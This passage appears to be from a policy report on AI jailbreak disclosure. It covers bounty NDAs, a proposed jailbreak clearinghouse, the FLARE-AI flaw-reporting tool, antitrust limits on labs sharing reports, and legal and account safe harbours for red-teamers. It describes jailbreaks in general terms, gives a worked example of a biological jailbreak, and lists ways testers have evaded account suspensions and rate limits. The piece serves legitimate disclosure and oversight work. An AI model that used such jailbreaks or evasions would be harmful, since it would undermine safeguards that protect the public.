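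A fix may also take a long time. Google says that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Each claim may be true of some jailbreaks, and it is hard to know in advance which kind one has found.

Even the ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks can be defended, because a technique that no longer works on one company's newest model may still work on an older model, on a competitor's model, or on the same model after a small change. Secrecy about the test questions is easier to justify. If the questions became public, entrants could prepare for them, and attackers would have a list of the details that experts consider most dangerous.

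These reasons support a ban on publication much better than a ban on private warnings. If a jailbreak still works on a competitor's model, that is a good reason not to post it online, but also a good reason to tell the competitor. The reasons also don't justify stopping participants from saying in general terms that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it. Without such information, governments and customers can't tell how often safeguards fail. Secrecy without a time limit also removes the pressure that a disclosure deadline such as CERT/CC's puts on companies to fix problems.

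NDAs may also put off some of the people the bounties are meant to attract. Moussouris, the bounty pioneer who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One user was interested in the work but thought signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away. Still, some jailbreakers choose to publish on social media, and an NDA can't stop people who haven't signed it from doing so.

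### Reporting without a bounty

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher who is not in a bounty program has no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer. This is too strong for Anthropic, which has had a public form for universal jailbreaks since May 2025. But a form helps only if the right people read the reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often had to contact staff they knew personally.

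They also tried Google's channels. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot describe the method that produced it. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, where it warns that it may take no action. Neither channel is much use for reporting a technique that works on hundreds of questions.

Barton-Cooper says he sent his jailbreak to the email address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives in its bounty rules for model problems, and got only an automated reply. Someone at the company may have read the report or acted on it, but a finder who hears nothing more can't tell whether to wait, try again or warn someone else.

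### The Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposal

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed four measures that developers could adopt at once, followed by an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports.

The first measure is a narrower NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Once the company had fixed the jailbreak, or a set period had passed, the researcher could describe her work in general terms. She could also tell government bodies and any other company whose models had the same problem. The most dangerous details could stay secret even if no complete fix ever arrived, so the researcher's right to speak would not depend on one. Deciding what counts as general is difficult because a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from its basic idea, so companies would need to give examples of what researchers may say.

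Developers would also publish their severity rubrics, ideally with a right of appeal. They would keep their reporting channels open all year and accept reports of jailbreaks across many kinds of harm, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties already run all year, but neither covers this range. Developers would regularly share jailbreak data and fixes, including datasets for training safeguards. The authors compare this to companies sharing crash data from self-driving cars.

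The clearinghouse would take in reports all year from users and researchers, check their identities, and ask them to accept the narrower kind of NDA. It would grade the reports against a single rubric, with outside specialists checking any output that appeared dangerous. It would then notify all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help the labs share fixes. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish with credit, pay them from a lab-financed fund, and release statistics on the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model.

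This would solve the biggest problem with today's bounties, which is that one company decides whether the others hear of a flaw. It would also let researchers earn money without depending on that company. But the identity checks may put off people who want to report anonymously, and their benefit is limited, because anyone reporting a jailbreak already knows how to use it. The checks make more sense for people who receive the test questions. Funding may also be difficult. If a lab refused to contribute, the clearinghouse would have to choose between warning it for free and leaving its users at risk. Warning it seems clearly better, but then other labs would have less reason to pay.

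Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He finds universal jailbreaks himself, so he could benefit from better terms and rewards. Gleave's FAR.AI works for OpenAI and the EU AI Office, among others, and a clearinghouse might well hire it as one of the outside specialists. Gleave also serves on the scientific panel for the EU AI Act and on the board of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Both men also know the problem well because of this work.

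### The standard flaw report

The idea of a central body for AI flaws predates this proposal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations, made three recommendations, which Longpre and Appel summarise.

The first is a standard flaw report. The finder identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. She also names the policy that the behaviour violates, adds tags to help the recipient judge urgency, and states how often any bad output occurs. A report on the biological jailbreak might list three model versions, the date of each test, and how often the technique produced an answer: 14 of 20 runs on the first model, 9 of 20 on the second and 3 of 20 on the third. Each company could then see that the problem extended beyond its own product.

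The second recommendation is that developers promise not to sue outside researchers who test in good faith, offer bounties for a wider range of flaws, and set up a reporting channel. The channel should let people report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw, so an ordinary email address is not enough.

The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who could help. These might include the developer, the supplier of the training data, the service that hosts the model, the makers of apps that use it, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), reports at the time tended either to get lost in a developer's inbox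 or to appear on social media, and neither ensured a fix.

This center would cover more kinds of flaws than the proposed jailbreak clearinghouse, including racial bias in medical imaging, so its staff would need to understand many unrelated subjects, or at least know whom to ask.

### How FLARE-AI handles a report

Several of the same researchers later built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), begins by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that some of the channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

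Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The others came from groups such as incident databases, bounty platforms, CERT/CC and CISA. The experts commented on early versions of the form, and security researchers tested it by reporting real flaws they had already found. Finders wanted a short form, while developers wanted details such as the model version and whether the finder had used the website or the API. The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in total.

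This consultation probably made the form easier to use, but Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They list this as future work and note that they mostly consulted North American and European organisations.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions. The first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the second asks whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers sort reports into four types:

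| | Someone with bad intent could use it | Nobody with bad intent is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm has occurred yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The third question is about child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material may itself be a crime, so if the answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities.

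For other reports, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. The finder tags the affected systems, and the software suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report. She can change this list, or download the report and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI stores no copy on its servers, which makes it a less attractive target for people looking for unfixed flaws. The finished report is a structured file that other organisations' software can read, so those organisations don't have to retype it.

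One route for reports is through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities, which Carnegie Mellon University says is connected to FLARE-AI. Staff from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review each report sent there and, if they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a note about the flaw or issue a CVE identifier. This gives finders access to people who have done such work for decades, though mostly on flaws that are easier to reproduce than jailbreaks.

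FLARE-AI's developers may have to connect their tool to a new platform, because the US government is replacing VINCE. CISA launched the successor, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and hosts it itself, according to French (2026) in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

The other routes were less developed when FLARE-AI opened. On 1 July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described FLARE-AI as a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They did not name those organisations. A finder who selected ten recipients on the form might still have to contact most of them herself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised on the design, but this does not commit them to act on the reports they receive.

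Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a researcher a day or more. If FLARE-AI's routing works as planned, one submission would be enough, but it could also become easier to send worthless reports to many organisations. If each organisation spends two hours reviewing a report, a false one sent to twelve organisations wastes 24 hours of their time. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* also mentions specialists' concern about filtering out irrelevant reports. It would be more efficient for one trusted body to check each report and forward only the valid ones.

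That is roughly what CERT/CC could do, so together the two systems provide much of the proposed clearinghouse. They don't pay finders or grade jailbreaks against a rubric all the labs have agreed on. The US government also has a clearinghouse project called Gold Eagle, but it is meant to coordinate repairs of software vulnerabilities. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises about it were overblown.

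### One jailbreak through both systems

In this example, the biological jailbreak works on models from three companies, A, B and C. Company A runs a bounty with the same terms as Anthropic's, B runs a similar one, and C offers only an email address. The researcher joins A's program, submits her jailbreak and receives $35,000. Two weeks later, A has adjusted its classifiers and the jailbreak no longer works on its models.

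She then asks A for permission to tell B and C. If A refuses or never answers, she has to stay silent. A might warn B through an agreement between the two companies, but C has no such agreement. Two months later, someone else discovers the technique and posts it on social media. A is prepared and B may be too, but C learns about the jailbreak at the same time as its attackers.

In the second version, she uses FLARE-AI, and its routing works fully. She answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet but someone with bad intent could use it, so the form classifies it as a vulnerability. She tags the three models, adds her prompts and success rates, and accepts the suggested recipients, which are the three companies and CERT/CC. CERT/CC checks the report and takes the case, though it could have declined. It contacts the companies and proposes to publish in 45 days.

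A again finishes its fix in two weeks, B needs five, and C doesn't reply. On the agreed date, CERT/CC reports in a short public note that A and B have fixed the problem and that C has not responded. It leaves out the prompts. Publishing the note puts pressure on C and warns its customers, but it also tells attackers which model to try. The researcher gets public credit but no money. If she needed the $35,000, she would probably have chosen A's bounty, so a shared system without rewards may miss some of the best reports.

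Telling more organisations also increases the risk of a leak. If each one had a 2% chance of leaking the prompts during the embargo, independently of the others, telling four instead of one would raise the total risk from 2% to about 8%. But somebody else may find the jailbreak anyway. If the chance of that during the embargo were 20%, warning B and C early would probably be worth the added risk. This assumes that they use the warning, because sending the full prompts to a company that never opens the message adds risk without protecting anyone.

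### What labs may tell each other

Developers can also exchange jailbreaks directly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any startup. The forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, although outsiders would see little evidence of confidential sharing.

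Developers often mention antitrust law as an obstacle. It restricts agreements that reduce competition, such as those between rivals on prices or output. According to an article in Just Security, company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs because it is unclear what the law permits, and a careful legal review may take too long when a flaw is urgent. The article is not a neutral source, since its writers advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's.

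That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July. It would protect good-faith exchanges of information about six kinds of AI risk. A jailbreak that substantially helped someone develop a biological weapon would qualify, but a model's bad mental health advice generally would not. If sued, companies would have to prove they had shared the information only for security purposes. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model because of such a risk if they notified the Justice Department first.

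Several current and former officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it might protect the largest labs from new competitors. Some smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

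The bill's progress is uncertain. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable relays a claim from one unnamed person that this had already happened.

The sceptics seem to have the better argument about jailbreak reports. A prompt, its success rate and a suggested fix contain no information about prices or release plans. In a 2014 statement, US antitrust agencies said competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and jailbreak reports are similar. Agreements to delay a model raise harder questions, because they limit what companies sell. Still, Lawfare argues that perceived legal risk alone can stop cautious companies from cooperating. A similar official statement about AI flaws could reassure them, though it would not prevent private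 lawsuits.

Antitrust law also doesn't explain the bounty NDAs. It may make a lab hesitate to contact a competitor, but it doesn't require the lab to forbid researchers from doing so.

### Who needs the dangerous details

Recipients need different parts of a report. The developer needs the prompts to reproduce the jailbreak and test a fix. A government body may need enough evidence to judge the danger, while the public mainly needs to know which models the jailbreak affected and whether the companies have fixed them. FLARE-AI's design partly reflects these needs, giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information.

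The finder can often leave the harmful answers out of the report. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which a developer can use to find the conversation in its own records. The finder then only has to describe the method and the success rate. Other companies can't look up that conversation, but they can run the prompts on their own models.

The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested a stricter arrangement, in which finders would send the sensitive evidence to the proper authority and file a separate report that omits it but identifies the affected model and the type of risk. The same method could work for reports about biological and chemical weapons, but FLARE-AI's opening questions single out child sexual abuse material. A report containing detailed weapons instructions could therefore go through the ordinary form, which sends some reports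 by email. FLARE-AI's developers should add a question about such content and a more secure way to deliver it before they connect more recipients.

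## Legal and account protection for good-faith testers

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to an AI company usually also reveals that she broke its terms of service. The company could close her account, and she may worry that it will sue. Bounties and disclosure policies give some testers permission in advance, but only for the systems and flaws they list. Some researchers have therefore asked AI companies for two broader promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise that good-faith research will not lead to legal action, and a technical safe harbour is a promise that it will not lead to suspended accounts.

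### What has happened to testers so far

Testers have lost accounts, but most of the legal risks they fear have not materialized. AI companies' usage policies forbid many requests regardless of purpose, so a researcher who tests whether a model will write hate speech breaks the same rule as someone who wants hate speech. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

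Midjourney suspended the most researchers. One was Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could closely imitate copyrighted pictures. The company suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and companies may make it harder by also blocking the user's credit card and email address. The paper withholds the details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons.

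A tester might face a lawsuit or prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking law, which covers access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. A jailbreaker with a paid account is allowed to use the model, so a company would have to argue that her prompts went beyond that permission. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in Van Buren v. United States (2021), when it held that people do not break this law merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose.

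Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company might claim that its safeguards are such a measure. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be a crime. This could worry bounty hunters more than academics, although bounty hunters who follow a program's rules have the company's permission.

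Longpre and colleagues point out that security researchers have already faced action under the CFAA, and that section 1201 hindered their work enough for them to seek an exemption. In the paper's closest example from AI, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI then alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself and had not sued a tester. Still, researchers could reasonably worry that a company will describe testing as hacking when the results threaten its interests.

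In a talk about the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers also fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test. A safe harbour could do little about this, because companies rarely have to explain why they didn't hire someone.

### How much research does fear prevent?

The evidence for a chilling effect comes largely from informal discussions among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues. Some researchers wait to see what others get away with before starting a project. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images might reveal worse problems. Others share sensitive findings only with close contacts, so companies and other researchers may learn of them late.

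Much of the research concentrates on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without risking an account. Fear of losing an account may partly explain this, but researchers also like downloadable models because they can inspect them in detail. OpenAI's models are popular subjects too, and Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI's enforcement is often lax.

This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is. The discussions left out people who had avoided safety research, so they could have missed those most strongly deterred. But people with a bad experience also have more reason to join a campaign for protection. A survey asking researchers who abandoned a project about cost and access, as well as fear, would better show what a safe harbour could change.

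### The two halves of the 2024 proposal

Under the legal half of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within the rules of its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

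The researcher would also have to test only permitted systems, report vulnerabilities promptly, and avoid harming users or their data. If she came across private data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. She would keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. These rules come from software security, but the protection would also cover testing for any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm.

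In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether research was in good faith. Such a safe harbour gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues want good faith to be judged by what the researcher did, under rules that she could rely on in court.

A company can give up only its own claims, so even a generous legal safe harbour would not prevent a prosecution. Some image and video tests carry this risk because some countries ban generating certain content, even to check a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, offer protections of their own.

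Testers need account protection as well as legal protection, because a company can promise never to sue and still let its software suspend every account that sends suspicious prompts. Under the proposed account protection, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and would reinstate accounts suspended by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests.

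To protect good-faith testers, a company needs some way to tell them from abusers. Trusted universities, nonprofits or public bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, approve its own researchers, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose the organisations, since a company choosing alone might pick only a few or leave out its critics.

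Alternatively, testers could appeal after a suspension. The company would publish its criteria, answer within a set time and explain its decision, and ideally an independent reviewer would be involved. In the 2024 comparison, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have any appeals process. People without an institution can appeal, but they may lose weeks of work while they wait. Vouching avoids that delay for people who belong to an approved organisation, so the two methods would work best together.

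### What developers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. This went beyond ordinary security research, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. The change offered legal protection but didn't guarantee that researchers would keep their accounts.

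Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. According to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic's disclosure policy was still narrow in January 2026. It defined good-faith research as testing information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and it allowed researchers to do only what was "minimally required" to prove that the vulnerability existed. This limit is sensible for someone who breaks into a database, because one record is enough to prove the vulnerability, but it fits badly with a study of how often a model gives dangerous advice, which may need thousands of answers.

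Developers have made more progress on access for people they approve. Anthropic's biology bounty and its access tiers for verified security professionals resemble vouching, except that the company chooses the testers itself. OpenAI likewise selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to use for each project. None of these programs protects researchers whom the company turns down.

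### HackerOne's safe harbour, clause by clause

On 20 January, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt instead of drafting their own. It supplements a similar statement for ordinary security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is less than a page long, and its main clauses are as follows.

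| Subject | What the company promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To treat good-faith AI research as authorised activity | Only on AI systems that the company owns or controls |
| Terms of service | To exempt the research from terms and usage policies that would interfere with it | "On a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Not to sue the researcher or report her, even for bypassing technical protections | She must report the research to the company while the program is active |
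| Claims by others | To take steps to make her good faith known | Only if she asks, and as far as the company has the information |

Under the statement's definition, a person acts in good faith if she is testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", works in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the information mainly to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users. The statement's examples of conduct that may fail this test include withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product.

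The phrase "unintended outcome" covers much more than security holes, so a study of a chatbot's medical advice should qualify. Research on bias is less certain to qualify. A hiring tool that ranks women lower has probably produced an unintended outcome, but a company could argue that studying it promotes fairness more than safety. The requirement to report is also awkward for a researcher who finds nothing wrong. She could send the company her null result to be safe, but few researchers would think to do this.

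The statement barely covers accounts. The exemption from the terms of service gives a suspended researcher a good argument, but the company doesn't promise an appeal, a deadline or reinstatement. HackerOne's framework therefore provides most of the legal protection in the 2024 proposal but little of the technical protection.

The statement also doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith. The accompanying guide, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, says that a company should not decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively, and that the two sides should look to common best practices if they disagree. Companies would do better to put these principles in the statement itself, because a researcher in a dispute will want to rely on its exact words.

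### Why the promise stops at the company's own systems

Suppose a shop runs a customer service assistant on an AI developer's model, hosted by a cloud company, and adopts HackerOne's statement. A researcher jailbreaks the assistant and gets it to reveal another customer's order. The shop has promised not to sue her, but the statement says explicitly that the shop cannot waive the rights of the developer or the cloud company, since neither agreed to the promise. If one of them complains, the shop can confirm that she acted in good faith, which may help her but doesn't oblige that company to drop the complaint.

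GitHub reduces a similar risk in its bounty. Before it shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company to commit not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. AI companies could easily copy these rules, which would suit jailbreaks particularly well because one technique may affect several developers.

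The number of companies that have adopted HackerOne's AI statement is unclear. The guide lists General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence among organisations that offer safe harbours, but does not specify whether these organisations' promises cover AI research. HackerOne switches on its security statement by default for every new program, but companies must opt in to the AI statement. Those that do show a badge on their program page. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks is on HackerOne, so researchers can check its page for the badge.

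Adoption also doesn't change which systems a program covers. A company could display the badge and still leave its newest model out of scope, so testers need to read both the promise of protection and the list of covered systems.

### What US prosecutors have promised

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition of such research, which covers testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. The tester must also use what she learns mainly to promote security or safety.

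Prompt injection that exposes a user's email easily fits this definition, but a model that gives bad advice about self-harm may not, because there is no security failure. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and presented its own framework as a step industry could take in the meantime.

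The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could change it without Congress. It is still useful because prison is a worse threat than a lawsuit. But it does least for people who measure a chatbot's everyday failures, whose position is the least clear, because few of them were ever likely to face federal charges.

### The failed copyright petition

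Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to let researchers study bias in generative AI, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023).

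The advocacy group Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics then argued for a broader exemption that would protect research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, whether or not it concerned security or safety (Hacking Policy Council, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024). Senator Mark Warner also supported an exemption (Cohen, *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*). Opponents replied that the proposal was too broad and its evidence "sparse" (IBM, *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*).

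The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the final rule left it out (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Petitioners must show that section 1201 itself hinders lawful uses. Shira Perlmutter, who led the Office, concluded that the harms they described came from companies' control of their online platforms (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address those harms.

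This reasoning is persuasive for the most common problem, account suspension. A copyright exemption would let a researcher bypass a technical lock without violating section 1201, but it would not require a company to give her an account. Even a successful petition would not have prevented the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues describe.

The refusal also helped researchers in one respect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office said that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a suspension, and evading limits on how quickly a user can send requests. The article reflects the views of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification and had reason to present the outcome favourably, but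 it acknowledges that the clarification is weaker than an exemption. Researchers who break encryption to study something other than security may still be liable, and the CFAA still applies to all three techniques. A court could also read section 1201 differently from the Office.

The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. Petitions closed on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted those for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). That overview names only a class on repair, so it does not show whether anyone petitioned again for an AI research exemption. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December. The existing exemption for security research will probably continue. It is listed in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Office intends to recommend renewing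 every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh.

In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg (2026) criticises the whole process, saying that in 2023 and 2024 dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours asking permission for activities that copyright law otherwise allows. AI researchers would have to repeat that effort every few years to keep an exemption, so a permanent change in the law would be better for them if they could get it.

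### New state laws and the EU code

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from a project that promotes safe harbours, examines ten recent frontier AI bills in seven American states. None contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model, although none creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable. The bills place duties on large developers, such as planning for catastrophic risks. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

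Using an AI model to test other systems raises a slightly different problem from testing the model itself. Suppose a hospital hires someone to test its network, and she uses a model to look for weaknesses. Michigan's bill would make developers plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and it does not mention whether the target gave permission. The bill covers only disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but Disclose.io expects developers to block any requests that look dangerous, including hers, because they have to guard against the capability that could cause such a disaster. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that labs refused such requests before the bills existed.

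Connecticut's law handles the distinction best. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so the hospital's test is not a cyberattack. But the law does not forbid developers from treating the test as misuse, so a legislature that wanted to protect testers would have to do so explicitly.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to doing this. Developers who sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, avoid deliberate misuse of user data and meet a few other conditions. Technical retaliation would presumably include suspending an account, so the code addresses both halves of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025.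 But the commitment concerns evaluators whom developers have selected for access, so it probably does not help someone who buys a subscription and starts testing.

### Three testers

An academic plans to send a chatbot 2,000 messages written as if by distressed teenagers, to measure how often it gives harmful advice about self-harm. After 300 messages, the company's software suspends her account. If six of the 300 answers were harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With 40 harmful answers in the full 2,000, the range would have been about 1.4% to 2.7%. The suspension makes her estimate much less precise, and she may also lose the account she needs for other work.

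A university researcher testing what a model shows teenagers is unlikely to be sued, so protection from account suspension would help her most. Her university could vouch for her before she starts. The company should then exempt her account from automatic suspension but give her the same model safeguards as everyone else. If it gave her a version that answered more freely, she would no longer be measuring what a real teenager sees.

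A hobbyist with no university to vouch for him, who finds a jailbreak and posts the full prompt on social media the same evening without telling the company, would fall outside both safe harbours. The 2024 proposal requires a waiting period, and HackerOne's statement protects only research that the finder reports. The company could fairly suspend him if the prompt gave real help with something dangerous. Suspending him for posting a screenshot of a rude poem would look petty, but neither safe harbour would clearly prevent it.

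A safe harbour would give the same hobbyist a reason to report the jailbreak, because he could keep his account and claim the credit after the agreed waiting period. But if the company could extend that period indefinitely, he would be in much the same position as someone bound by a bounty's open-ended NDA, and he might prefer to post the jailbreak at once.

A criminal might use a model to write malware, then claim to be a researcher when the company suspends his account. Legal protection would not cover him, because he reported no flaw and used the results to harm people. His appeal against the suspension should also fail, since he would have no research plan, sponsor or record of careful testing. A cleverer criminal might report one real jailbreak to appear legitimate while exploiting another, so a company should treat a report as evidence of good faith, but not as proof.

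### Does protection shelter misuse?

Critics of safe harbours can cite this last case to argue that any exemption for researchers will also attract people posing as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which others can examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. Usage policies are unlikely to deter someone willing to commit fraud, but Longpre and colleagues argue that current rules do discourage honest testers from looking for the flaws that malicious users already exploit.

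These replies work well for legal protection. Lawsuits come after the testing, when a court can see what the tester did with the results. A company would give up only the ability to sue people who had acted responsibly, which it has little legitimate reason to do.

Protection from account suspension is harder to defend than legal protection because suspension can prevent harm before it happens, for instance by cutting off someone who keeps retrying an unreliable jailbreak. If that person could keep their account by claiming to be a researcher, the company would have weakened one of its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that separating researchers from abusers is hard to do without notable costs to developers, though they consider the problem tractable.

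Appeals need care because even a reviewer who is rarely fooled can let in many impostors alongside the real researchers. Suppose 1,000 suspended users appeal as researchers and only 50 are genuine. If a reviewer correctly reinstates 90% of the genuine ones and mistakenly reinstates 2% of the others, she restores 45 researchers and 19 impostors, so about 30% of the people she lets back in are impostors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they can do with the model. Making a chatbot write insults is a nuisance, but getting help with a biological weapon could be a serious danger.

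Companies could set different rules for different subjects. For self-harm advice, bias and most other everyday failures, an appeal with a modest standard of proof would probably be enough. Users would stay suspended until they won their appeal, so an impostor would gain nothing by filing one and waiting. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, a company could require an institution to vouch for the tester beforehand and keep records of the work. This would exclude some talented hobbyists from the most dangerous tests, unless an institution agreed to supervise them. The institution would have good reason to supervise them properly, because the company could revoke the institution's keys after one serious case of misuse.

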